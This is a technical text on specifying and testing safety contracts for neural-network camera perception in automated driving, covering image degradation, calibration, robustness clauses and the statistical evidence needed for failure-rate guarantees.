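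*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) measured how resolution and blur affect several object detectors, though on overhead images rather than images from a car. When each pixel covered 200 cm of ground instead of 100 cm, the detection score fell by 3.9 to 7.8 percentage points. Very strong blur also reduced the score, but moderate changes in sharpness did not change detection proportionally. Engineers therefore can't measure performance at two levels of blur and interpolate linearly between them.

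Blur reduces the detail in the image of the car, even though the car is still 40 pixels wide. Suppose the optics spread each point of light into a round spot whose brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel. The spot is about 2.4 pixels wide at half its peak brightness, so only 17 of them fit side by side across the car. By this rough count, the blur removes slightly more detail than halving the resolution would. With a standard deviation of two pixels, only eight or nine spots fit. The camera would still pass a test that counts pixels per metre, so the contract needs a separate limit on blur.

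### Haze, contrast and blur in DeepCert

A developer who wants to set limits has to degrade images step by step and record where the network begins to fail. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, built a tool for this purpose. It applies haze, contrast change or blur to an image at a strength ε between 0 and 1. For haze, the new value of each pixel is

x′ = (1 − ε) x + ε C

where x is the original value and C the colour of the haze. At ε = 1 the image is a uniform patch of colour. The contrast change makes dark areas darker and bright areas brighter, and the blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. For every image, the tool repeatedly halves the range of ε to find a strength at which the classifier's answer becomes wrong.

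Paterson and colleagues tested six classifiers on 32 × 32 pixel images of seven types of German speed-limit sign. Without haze, their accuracy ranged from 81.6 to 98.8 per cent. The classifier that was most accurate on clean images was no longer the most accurate once haze strength reached about 0.7. A simpler classifier was the best in its group on clean images, but even a little haze made it less accurate than another in the group. The ranking also depended on the type of degradation, as the best classifier over most of the haze range was not the best under contrast change. A carmaker that chooses a network by its score on clean images may therefore choose the wrong one for its ODD.

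Both of the best classifiers recognised the 50 km/h sign at every strength of haze, but only because they also gave that answer for a uniform patch of colour. A test that used only this sign would have found perfect robustness to haze even in a network that could no longer extract any information from the image.

The haze strength can be converted into metres of visibility, which an assumption about fog needs. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, so for an object at distance d in uniform fog:

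ε = 1 − 0.05^(d / V)

With 300 m of visibility, a car 150 m away has a haze strength of 0.78. With 1,000 m, which a driver would hardly call fog, the haze strength is still 0.36, so about a third of the light from the direction of the car comes from the haze. The experiment is limited because DeepCert applies the same haze strength to the whole image, whereas in real fog it increases with distance, as in the formula.

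Testing at individual haze strengths can also miss failures. Paterson and colleagues therefore ran a formal check, which translates the network into mathematical constraints and searches all strengths up to a limit at once. For 30 sign images on each of two small classifiers, the check agreed with the tests. On a second set of images, showing animals and vehicles, it found a failure that the tests had missed. In the tests, one classifier appeared to recognise a truck up to a strength of 0.365. The check showed that it already classified the truck as a car at 0.0723, recognised it again at 0.18 and classified it as a bird at 0.365. A correct answer at the limit value therefore does not show that all lighter haze is safe. The check needs a lot of computing time, and Paterson and colleagues applied it only to classifiers much smaller and simpler than a network that searches an image 3,840 pixels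 wide.

### Rain and dirt on automotive cameras

Drops on an exposed lens can do far more damage than these gradual losses. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) mounted a camera outside their research car and recorded a pedestrian for 100 seconds under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Frames in which the network detected the pedestrian |
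|---|---|
| Dry lens | 100% |
| Rain | 8.3% |
| Rain, with an air jet blowing across the lens | 41.6% |

In the rain, the network detected the pedestrian in about one frame in twelve, while the example contract tolerates gaps of at most three frames. Even with the air jet, it missed the pedestrian in more than half the frames. The test was small and used an old, compact detector (YOLOv4-tiny), so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. A camera behind the windscreen also has wipers to clear the rain in front of it. Still, the network performed perfectly with a dry lens, and a developer could not have predicted the wet-lens failures from that result.

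Rain in the air can also affect detection. *GSRAIN* (2026) added simulated rain to reconstructed driving scenes and ran two detectors on them. One recognised a truck in the dry scene with a confidence of 0.63. Its confidence fell to 0.41 as the rain increased, and at 8.5 mm of rain per hour it classified the truck as a car. The other detector classified the truck as a car from the start and became more confident in this error as the rain increased. A falling confidence score is therefore an unreliable sign that rain has exceeded the contract's limit. In a simulated drive in which another vehicle cut in, collisions occurred at 8.5 and 12 mm per hour.

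For dirt, developers can add artificial stains to existing recordings. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) does this for a public driving dataset, with dirt and water blur at three levels of severity, soiling patterns and scratches. Because the scene behind the stains stays the same, a developer can attribute any additional miss to the stain and look for the severity at which misses become unacceptable. Detecting real dirt during a drive is a separate task. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found imprecise labels and overlap between training and test data in a dataset widely used for this task.

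### Optical measures for people and for networks

Carmakers have checked the optical quality of windscreens for decades, mostly for human drivers. According to *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (Wolf, Ulrich and Braun, 2023), a windscreen was considered acceptable if it hardly affected what the driver saw. Unlike a driver's eyes, which move and refocus, a camera stays behind the same small patch of glass for years. Long-range cameras are especially sensitive to blur from the glass because they magnify the scene, so a blur that used to fit within one pixel now spreads over several.

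The industry mainly assesses windscreens by their refractive power, which is how strongly the glass acts as a lens. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun showed mathematically that refractive power does not capture some distortions of the light wave that affect networks. The newer alternative is the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of contrast that remains when the camera photographs a pattern of fine stripes. Suppliers often specify it at "half-Nyquist", meaning stripes that repeat every four pixels. At 150 m, four pixels cover 18 cm on the stationary car, roughly the size of a tail light.

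A single MTF value also predicted the network's performance poorly. In their 2024 experiment with simulated windscreens, Wolf and colleagues correlated several optical measures with that performance. Such a correlation is near 0 for unrelated quantities and near 1 when one determines the other. It was 0.54 for the MTF at half-Nyquist and 0.75 for the Strehl ratio, which compares the area under the whole MTF curve with that of a perfect lens. The difference arises because strong blur makes the MTF curve rise and fall instead of falling steadily as the stripes become finer, so its value at one stripe width can be high even when the image is poor.

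The earlier *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor, 2023) found the same ranking of measures with two other networks. It also found that accuracy fell faster than confidence as the windscreens got worse. A poor windscreen can thus break the example contract's guarantee that about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Both studies simulated the windscreens and relied largely on networks that label pixels, a task that is probably more sensitive to blur than detecting whole cars. Their results are good evidence against relying on one MTF value, but they don't provide a limit for a car detector.

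*Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) argued that engineers should judge an imaging system by how well it serves its task, and varied pixel size and exposure time in simulation to see how they affected a network's detection of cars. Engineers can use the same approach to set an inspection limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the network meets its guarantee in tests down to a Strehl ratio of 0.5. The engineer adds 0.05 for differences between measuring devices and 0.05 for ageing, so the factory rejects every camera and windscreen pair below 0.6. Braun (2022), in *Automotive mass production of camera systems*, treats such end-of-line inspection limits as part of the safety argument for the whole system.

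For the limits to work, supplier and carmaker must measure in the same way. In 2023, Wolf, Ulrich and Braun described MTF comparisons between two laboratories as difficult and error-prone, even with nominally identical equipment. The engineering association IEEE set up a working group called P2020 in 2016 to address this kind of ambiguity. Its standard, IEEE 2020-2024, appeared in March 2025, according to Imatest's *IEEE 2020*, a page by a maker of camera tests that helped write it. The standard covers seven indicators:

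- flare (stray light in the lens)
- geometric calibration
- noise
- dynamic range, the span between the darkest and brightest details the camera can record
- spatial frequency response, a measure of sharpness closely related to the MTF
- flicker, which occurs when LED lamps pulse faster than the eye can see and the camera records them as dark in some frames
- contrast

The IEEE Standards Association's *P2020* page describes the document as a set of test methods that lets carmakers and suppliers compare cameras. The image-quality row of the example contract could cite its methods for measuring glare, contrast and blur. The values in that row would still have to come from tests of the particular network.

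### Several small degradations at once

An image can meet separate limits on lens blur and motion blur and still lose more contrast than either limit allows. Suppose the contract requires at least 50 per cent of the contrast of four-pixel stripes to survive the lens, and the same share to survive motion blur. On a rough road, 55 per cent survives each, so both requirements are met. But when the sources of blur are independent, the surviving fractions multiply, and only about 30 per cent of the contrast reaches the network.

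The separate effects of the windscreen and the lens cannot simply be multiplied. As Wolf and colleagues showed in their analysis of windscreens, the two form one optical system, and their distortions combine before the light reaches the sensor. A windscreen that shifts the focus slightly forward can correct one camera's focus and worsen another's. The image can therefore be blurred even when the glass and the camera are each within their limits, and only testing them together would reveal this.

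Geometric errors add up in a similar way. Mounting the camera 2 cm too low adds 2.3 m to the estimated distance to the stationary car, and pointing it a hundredth of a degree too far down adds 3.1 m. Together they add 5.5 m, more than the 5 m the contract allows. If the frame is also 50 ms older than its time stamp indicates, the total error exceeds 7 m.

Some degradations also make each other worse. Dirt that is barely noticeable under a cloudy sky stands out against a bright background, so *Occluded nuScenes* makes its simulated dirt stronger in bright parts of the image. A slightly dirty windscreen and a low sun may together hide a car, even if each is harmless alone.

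Researchers have studied combinations of camera faults very little, according to Possenti and colleagues, and the number of possible tests is one likely reason. Their toolkit simulates 41 camera faults at four levels of severity, which makes 164 tests for single faults. Testing every pair of faults at every combination of levels would take 13,120 tests, even without varying the scene. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* includes a few pairs, such as rain with a dirty lens, but it tests localisation rather than car detection.

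A carmaker can tighten each separate limit until even the worst permitted combination lies within the tested range. This is simple to check, but it rules out many images that the network could handle, so the automation is available less often. A joint limit might instead permit low contrast on a dry day and forbid it in rain. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, offer a way to find such limits. They group driving images by conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast, and count how often the network is wrong in each group. The groups with few errors then describe the permitted combinations.

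This works well only for combinations that occur often in the recordings. Salvi and colleagues add an allowance for chance to each error rate, and it grows as the number of images of a combination falls. For a measured error rate of 5 per cent and a confidence level of 95 per cent, the allowance is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 images and 4.3 points with 100. Few images are likely to show a low sun on a wet, dirty windscreen, so a carmaker would have to record that combination deliberately or exclude it from the contract.

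## Why guarantees are hard to specify for a neural classifier

Limits on the camera image determine which frames the contract covers. For those frames the guarantee has to state which output is correct, but developers use learning because nobody can write that down for every image. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about machine vision in general. A colour frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels consists of about 25 million values between 0 and 255, so the number of possible frames has about 60 million digits. Almost all of these frames are noise, and if engineers had a rule that picked out the ones with a stationary car in the lane, they could program it instead of training a network.

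Burton considers a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. He instead uses constraints on the output, which may tolerate limited deviations from the truth on individual inputs. These constraints must still express what people want from the system. The semantic gap is the difference between that intention and the written specification. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the size of this gap to the transfer of complex perception from an accountable human to a learned component. A driving instructor never has to define "car", because the learner already knows what a car is and knows not to hit other things either.

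The example contract has such a gap because it covers only cars. A network could miss a truck standing across the lane without breaking the contract. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) describes a fatal accident in which Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin.

### Refining "detect a pedestrian in the road"

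On a motorway, the pedestrian in Burton's vague requirement is most likely someone who has left a broken-down car. The numbers below are illustrative.

Engineers first have to decide who counts as a pedestrian. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, suggest that the specification list a person's pose, size, movement, activity and clothing, as well as light and occlusion. The person may be kneeling beside a wheel, lying on the road after a crash, or pushing a bicycle, like the woman an Uber test car ran over in 2018. The pedestrian class may also be too broad. The *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from the German research and industry network SafeTRANS, gives the example of a database that labels people only as pedestrians. A system trained on it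 might expect a child to watch the traffic as an adult would, but the child may run after a ball instead.

"In the road" is also vague. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 6 m while the vehicle covers the 150 m, so someone on the hard shoulder can be in the lane when the vehicle arrives. The requirement therefore has to include the hard shoulder.

The vehicle needs the same 150 m to stop for a person as for a car, but a person 0.5 m wide and 1.75 m tall covers only 11 by 39 pixels at that distance. A network that needs objects to be 30 pixels wide would not detect the person until 55 m. If a broken-down car hides the person's lower half, only about 19 pixels of height remain. A guarantee that covers people who are "at least half visible" is imprecise, because a head and shoulders look nothing like a pair of legs, and a network may recognise one and miss the other.

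The number of consecutive misses that the vehicle can tolerate depends on its speed. In the example, each missed frame reduces the 5 m margin by 1.2 m. If nothing else reduces the margin, the vehicle can miss at most four frames before the person appears on the object list.

After these steps, the requirement might read: "Report every person who stands, walks, kneels or lies in the lane or on the hard shoulder, with at least the upper or the lower half of the body visible, within 0.5 s of the moment the person is 150 m away." Testers can work with this, but it is unclear whether it covers a person in a wheelchair or one carrying a mattress. Engineers can add each case they think of, but they have no test for whether the list is complete. They also have to show that meeting the refined requirement is enough to keep the vehicle safe. *The missing link* (2021), by Salay, Czarnecki and others,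 found that earlier work offered no general method for connecting vehicle requirements to perception requirements.

### Four clauses that hold while the vehicle is unsafe

Burton's four kinds of guarantee concern the task, accuracy, robustness and certainty. A network can meet a reasonable guarantee of each kind and still endanger the vehicle.

A contract clause might require the network to report cars, lorries, buses and motorcycles at distances from 5 to 150 m. Testers would record each type at many distances, label the recordings and check whether the network missed any vehicles. The network can pass this test and still fail to report a pallet that has fallen off a lorry, which the clause does not list. *UniSTPA* (2025), a hazard analysis of a motorway driving system, lists poor detection of debris and lost cargo among the hazards that can arise during training.

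An accuracy guarantee might allow the network to miss a stationary car in at most 1 per cent of frames, which testers measure by comparing its output with the labels. An approach from 150 m takes about 125 frames at constant speed, so the guarantee permits 125 misses over 100 approaches. These misses do no harm if they are isolated, but if they all fall in one approach, the network never reports that car. Burton therefore suggests additional limits on successive errors and on how errors are distributed across types of input.

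A detection can also count as correct even though its box is misplaced. Testers often accept a box if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A car 1.5 m tall is 33 pixels tall at 150 m. If the lower edge of its box is six pixels too high, the overlap is still 82 per cent. But as with a tilted camera, this error raises a distance estimated from the lower edge to about 190 m, and the automated vehicle would brake too late.

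A robustness clause might state that a reported car must not disappear when each pixel value changes by at most 2 out of 255. Testers can add noise to recorded images or search for the most harmful change. They can also try to prove the property by bound propagation. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes this method, in which a program reads the trained weights and passes a range of inputs through the layers to obtain a range that must contain the output. However, the clause only protects cars that the network reports in the original image. It still holds if the network misses a car in that image and in every altered version.

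### Calibration

The fourth kind of guarantee, like the example contract's clause on confidence scores, requires the network to be calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. To test this, developers group detections with similar scores and count the correct ones in each group. If 800 of 1,000 detections scored around 0.8 are correct, the network is calibrated at that score. If only 650 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a planner that relies on the scores will treat these detections as more reliable than they are.

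Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration where it matters. In this invented example, the 1,000 detections are split by distance:

| Distance | Detections scored around 0.8 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 m | 900 | 760 | 84% |
| 75 to 150 m | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The guarantee holds for the whole set, but most of these detections are wrong at the distances where a vehicle at 130 km/h has to start braking. Testers can require calibration separately for each distance, but they then need enough data for each distance and for every other condition that might matter.

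Calibration of reported objects does not cover objects the network misses, because a missed car has no score. A classifier can be calibrated and still be useless. If one frame in a hundred shows a stationary car, a classifier that gives every frame a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but it misses every one of those cars at any sensible threshold. A calibration clause is therefore useful only alongside a limit on false negatives.

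Unfamiliar objects make guarantees even harder to specify. SafeTRANS warns that neural networks are overconfident, particularly on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data they were trained on. In its roadmap, written in 2021 and published in 2023, it described calibrating networks for familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same time as an unsolved problem. The 80 per cent in the example contract therefore applies only to scenes that resemble the test data.

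### Small pixel changes and natural variation

Research on robustness often uses a limit like the one in the sample clause. For an image x, the network must give the same answer for every image x′ with

max |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

where j runs over all pixel values. Mathematicians call this set of images an l_p-ball (here with p = ∞), and its appeal is that a computer can search it or derive bounds for it.

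SafeTRANS objects that such sets are detached from the requirements of real applications. If vibration shifts the image by one pixel, a person sees no difference. But along the edge of a dark car on a bright road, a pixel value may jump from 30 to 180, a change of 150 when the example contract allows only 2. The contract's set also includes countless patterns of tiny changes that no camera would produce.

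The roadmap also criticises the method for taking little account of how serious an error is. A change that makes the network call a car a lorry counts the same as one that makes it miss the car. Robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to another, so developers have to enforce each kind separately, and training for robustness typically reduces performance. SafeTRANS would rather concentrate on changes that are likely to occur naturally and could affect safety.

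Small-change guarantees fit the clause on camera noise in the example contract quite well, because noise changes many pixels slightly. They are much weaker evidence about rain, glare or a dirty windscreen, so engineers have to test for these separately.

### Unequal errors and unknown objects

An accuracy figure counts every misclassification equally, even though some are more dangerous than others. A vehicle will still brake if its network classifies a stationary car as a lorry, but it may drive into the car if the network classifies it as a road sign beside the lane. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg address this problem for traffic signs in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*. They examine how similar the signs are, rate how vulnerable the classifier is to each confusion, and combine that rating with the severity of the consequences. Riskier confusions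 then need stronger evidence in the safety argument. For example, the argument would need more evidence about a speed limit of 30 being misread as 80 than about the reverse, although the signs are equally similar in both cases.

Gauerhof also concludes that the network with the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing networks, may not be safe enough, and that one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

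A classifier also has a fixed set of classes, but new kinds of objects keep appearing on roads. Suppose its only classes are cars, lorries and road signs. Given an image of an overturned caravan, it has to divide a total score of one among these three, and it may give 0.7 to "road sign". Developers can add a class for everything else, but the network learns that class from examples too, so it may still mislabel an object missing from those examples.

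Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty of listing obstacle types by defining obstacles by size and position instead. A guarantee to report "any solid object more than 20 cm tall in the lane" covers a caravan or a pallet without naming either. The word "solid" is still a problem, because a camera cannot easily tell a piece of tyre from a shadow or a plastic bag.

### Driving networks without an object list

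Every clause so far depends on an object list that testers can compare with ground truth. An end-to-end network, in the narrowest sense, turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands, so it has no object list to check for a missing stationary car. Engineers can only write a guarantee for the resulting motion, such as "the vehicle stops before the car". Perception and planning then share one contract, and a failed test doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the car or planned badly.

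Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the appeal of end-to-end networks to weaknesses in the conventional pipeline. A perception module may score well on detection without providing what the planner needs, and an object list may leave out useful information from the image. But they note that many recent end-to-end systems still represent objects, lanes or occupied space internally, and train these representations together with the planner.

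Even an end-to-end driving model can provide an interface for a contract. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses TransFuser++, an end-to-end model whose designers did not intend it to be split into modules. The model still produces obstacle detections and lane estimates, which a separate safety layer can use during the drive.

A guarantee for these internal outputs is still weaker than one for a conventional object list, because an end-to-end network's plan may depend on other internal signals, whereas a conventional planner works from the list. The network could detect a stationary car correctly and yet plan a path through it. Engineers would have to show that the plan is consistent with the detections, or have an independent safety layer act on them.

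*Testing Between the Test Cases* calculates bounds on steering commands under image disturbances, including disturbance strengths between those that engineers tested. These bounds limit how far a disturbance can change a command, but they do not establish that the original command was correct. *UniSTPA* sets requirements for the whole life cycle and adds monitors for the vehicle's motion, perception and planned path. Chen (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, divides the safety argument for an end-to-end system into requirements, testing and post-release phases. These approaches organise the evidence, but someone must still define what counts as correct driving. Guan and colleagues list safety assurance during operation as an open problem in the field.

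### Partial specifications

Engineers who cannot define a classifier's correct output can still write a partial specification, which states a few properties that any correct output must have and leaves the rest to training. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed the software requirements of ISO 26262 and adapted them to machine learning.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes a formal language for such properties, so that a program can check them automatically. As an illustration, let L(t) mean that a particular stationary car is on the object list in frame t. The example contract's limit of three missing frames in a row then becomes:

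L(t) ⇒ L(t+1) ∨ L(t+2) ∨ L(t+3) ∨ L(t+4)

The formula must hold for every frame until the vehicle has stopped or left the lane. It would catch a network that repeatedly loses a car for long stretches, and checking it needs no hand-labeled images if software can track the car from frame to frame. But like any implication, the formula is true whenever its premise, L(t), is false, so a network that never reports the car satisfies it in every frame. Partial specifications are good at exposing inconsistent output, but the contract also needs a clause that requires the network to report the car in the first place.

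### Requirements based on human vision

Hu, Salay and colleagues use human vision to decide how much image change a network must tolerate. Under their principle, a change that doesn't affect a person's decision should not affect the network's either. This covers a wider range of changes than the tiny pixel changes considered in much robustness research. In their examples, people easily recognise cars in images with altered brightness or added noise, while ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fails on some of them.

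They measure the change between an original image and an altered one with a score Δ. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise

Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF ("visual information fidelity") is an established measure of image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy. The score is more useful than the setting of an image filter, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark image makes a car easier to see, but brightening an already bright one makes it harder.

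About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars under eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise. From their answers, Hu and colleagues estimated the largest Δ that left human performance unaffected, and derived two requirements:

- **Correctness preservation:** within the range that people tolerate, the network must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. For frost, the range extends to Δ = 0.84.
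- **Prediction preservation:** within its range, the network must keep its answers as consistently as people do, whether or not they were right. For frost, the range extends to Δ = 0.91.

Testing 13 image classifiers this way revealed weaknesses that existing methods had missed. The thresholds come from measurements on people, so suppliers cannot choose limits to suit their networks. Unlike the windscreen checks for human drivers, the approach uses human vision only to set the target, and testers measure the network directly.

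The requirements are relative, however. A network that recognises 70 per cent of cars in clear images passes the correctness test if it also recognises 70 per cent in frosted ones. The experiments also tested classification of single images, which is easier than finding a car 40 pixels wide in a large frame and keeping track of it. And where people can't see either, as in thick fog, the requirements don't constrain the network. They could set a contract's minimum for robustness, but the contract would still need an absolute limit on misses and an assumption that excludes thick fog.

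### Weighting errors by their effect on safety

Another approach accepts that a network will make errors and judges them by their effect, since the same number of false negatives can have different consequences. Suppose the network in the example misses the stationary car for thirty consecutive frames, or one second. If this happens while the vehicle is between 186 m and 150 m from the car, it can still stop in time. If the thirty misses instead delay the car's entry on the object list from 132 m to 96 m, the vehicle hits it at about 69 km/h.

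*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) treats an object as relevant if minimum rules of behaviour require the vehicle to react to it. These rules are meant to hold for different planners, so testers can apply them to recorded data without knowing which planner the vehicle will use. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses such effects in training. Its rules assign a number to a whole sequence of events, with zero for full compliance and higher values for more severe violations. For the stationary car, the number could be the speed at impact.

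If the predictions behind the weights are wrong, the weights will be wrong too. A lorry in the next lane may seem irrelevant until it pulls across. Testers can treat any vehicle that might pull out as relevant, but in dense traffic that may include nearly every vehicle, and the weighting then has little effect. Testers can also weight only the errors they can identify, so they still need to know what was really on the road. Even so, weighting is the most useful of the three replies for the example contract, because it measures error by the harm the contract is meant to prevent. Engineers can take the idea further and calculate the permitted error from the control loop, as with the perception contracts in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026).

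### Apollo on a Dutch highway

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) is a case study that assessed a complete perception system against written requirements. The system was part of version 7.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving software started by the Chinese company Baidu, and was assessed for use on a 3.4 km stretch of the A270 in the Netherlands.

The researchers first described the road and its conditions as an ODD. They then analysed what could go wrong there, rated the risks and set safety goals for the whole vehicle. They used fault trees, which trace a hazard back to its possible causes, to translate these goals into goals for individual components. They derived 58 safety requirements from the component goals, in separate lists for traditional software and for machine learning. They then searched Apollo's documents and code for design decisions that addressed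 each requirement.

Apollo fulfilled 38 of the 58 requirements at the design level, including all those for traditional software. The 20 it did not fulfill were all specific to machine learning and made up most of the requirements of that kind.

The study may overstate or understate how well Apollo meets the requirements. It counts a requirement as fulfilled at the design level if the design includes a suitable measure, but it did not test on the road whether the measure works. Some of the gaps it found may reflect missing documents. A researcher can find a time limit or a range check by reading the code, but evidence about the choice of training data is in the training records, which an open-source project may not publish. A carmaker that used Apollo would have to get those records from Apollo's developers or produce the evidence itself.

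## Failure rates and the evidence for a guarantee

One missed car on a clear day breaks a contract that must hold for every input. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible approaches to a stationary car, so they can never rule out such a miss. Burton therefore requires the contract to hold with at least a minimum probability, which engineers have to infer from evidence.

### The contract as a probability

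The network fulfils the probabilistic contract if

[Σ P(i) over all i ∈ I with A(i) and G(i, M(i))] / [Σ P(i) over all i ∈ I with A(i)] ≥ AC

As in the logical form of the contract, i is an input (here a whole approach to a stationary car) from the set I, A and G are the assumptions and guarantees, and M is the network with its post-processing. P(i) is the probability that input i occurs within the ODD, and these probabilities add up to one. AC is the acceptance criterion, which Burton states as a minimum probability of success, so the highest tolerable failure rate is 1 − AC.

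The fraction is the probability that the guarantees hold, given that the assumptions hold. Suppose the assumptions hold in 90 per cent of approaches, and in 89.1 per cent of all approaches they hold and the network also reports the car in time. The fraction is then 0.891 / 0.9 = 0.99. Approaches in thick fog fall outside the assumptions, so they count towards neither number, and misses in fog do not lower the result.

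Nobody knows P(i) exactly for a road. Testers instead count failures in a set of recorded inputs, which gives the measured failure rate λ:

λ = (number of tested inputs with A(i) true and G(i, M(i)) false) / (number of tested inputs with A(i) true)

They then check whether 1 − λ > AC. If 9,000 recorded approaches meet the assumptions and the network breaks its guarantee in nine of them, λ is 0.1 per cent. This estimate weights every recorded approach equally, so it is fair only if each kind of approach appears in the recordings about as often as it occurs on the road.

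ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria and also validation targets, the measurable values that serve as evidence for them. Burton writes a validation target as

E(S, M) ≥ VT

where S is a set of test inputs that all meet the assumptions, E is a measurement on that set, and VT is the target value. In the simplest case, E is the share of tests that the network passes. A carmaker might accept at most one missed car in a million encounters. As evidence, it might require the network to report 99.9 per cent of stationary cars in recorded approaches and to tolerate a certain amount of glare in simulation. Meeting both targets does not prove that the network meets the criterion. Burton calls the remaining inference a "leap of faith" and wants developers to choose evidence that keeps it small.

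### Misses per image and misses per object

A failure rate can be given per image or per object, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose a network recognises an object in 99 per cent of images, and the camera takes 100 images a second. To lose the object for 0.1 s, the network has to miss it in ten images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At 360,000 images an hour, such a loss would happen about once in 30 billion years.

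If the misses are fully correlated, the network recognises an object either in every image or in none. It still succeeds on 99 per cent of images, but it misses one object in a hundred in every image of that object.

Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. A simple model sets the probability that a miss follows a miss and keeps the success rate at 99 per cent throughout:

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability that a given image and the next nine are all misses |
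|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 51,200 |
| 90% | 1 in 258 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 100 |

Consecutive images of a distant car are far from independent, because they share the car's shape, the light, the background and the dirt on the windscreen. For the example contract, testers should therefore count each approach as a single success or failure.

The contract can also limit how errors cluster. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), which catalogues the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, describes a safety guarantee that holds only if at most k measurements are missing in every window of m. The example contract allows at most three missed frames in a row. A network could meet that limit and still miss the car in 75 per cent of frames, by repeatedly missing three frames and reporting one. A limit of three misses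 in any ten frames would exclude this pattern.

### Three million encounters without a miss

How many encounters do testers need? If the network misses a stationary car with probability p, it gets through n independent encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

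With 300 encounters and no miss, the bound is 1 per cent. A bound of one in a million requires about three million encounters with no miss, or about 4.7 million if the network misses one car.

Suppose a vehicle encounters a stationary car in its lane once every 10,000 km. Three million encounters would then require 30 billion km of driving. A test fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 100,000 km a year, would need 300 years to cover that distance.

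The formula requires independent trials, so counting frames instead of approaches would overstate the evidence. An approach from 150 m has about 125 frames, and 24,000 approaches would supply three million, but 125 nearly identical views of one car are closer to a single trial. Ten thousand passes of the same parked car on a test track have the same problem.

Sampling alone is impractical for demonstrating still smaller error rates. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) cites an estimate that demonstrating a misclassification probability of 10⁻¹² would require about 10¹³ samples.

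### Test conditions and driving conditions

The composition of the test set matters as much as its size. Take a contract that, unlike the example contract, also covers night driving. The network misses 0.1 per cent of stationary cars in clear weather and 5 per cent in night rain. Its overall failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs:

| Share of clear weather / night rain | Calculation | Failure rate |
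|---|---|---|
| Test set, 90 / 10 | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% | 0.59% |
| Actual driving, 98 / 2 | 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% | 0.2% |
| Actual driving, 80 / 20 | 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% | 1.08% |

If the carmaker tolerates a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, the network exceeds that limit on the test set but meets it for the drivers in the second row of the table. For those in the third row, the miss rate is twice the limit. Even for the drivers in the second row, about half of all misses happen in night rain, which accounts for 2 per cent of driving.

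Testers can report a failure rate for each condition and weight the rates by how often people drive in each. They can also require the network to meet a target in every condition, which protects the driver who commutes on wet winter nights but requires more data. Five kinds of weather, four of light and three of road surface make 60 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 1 per cent in each combination takes 300 encounters without a failure, or 18,000 in total, and bounding it at 0.1 per cent takes 180,000 in total.

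Errors also vary with distance, as in the calibration example. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) varies its statistical bound on perception error with the vehicle's state, partly to avoid needless caution.

### Evidence beyond the failure rate

Burton expects that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough, because failures cluster around particular weaknesses and a random sample may contain few examples of them.

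Developers can look for those weaknesses directly with targeted tests. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) divides driving data into "slices", named subsets that represent risky conditions, and directs more testing to slices likely to reveal dangerous misses. For the example contract, a slice might contain dark cars against a low sun. If the network misses 50 cars in 1,000 such approaches, developers know where to improve it. But if they add these approaches to a random sample without reweighting, they will greatly overestimate the overall failure rate.

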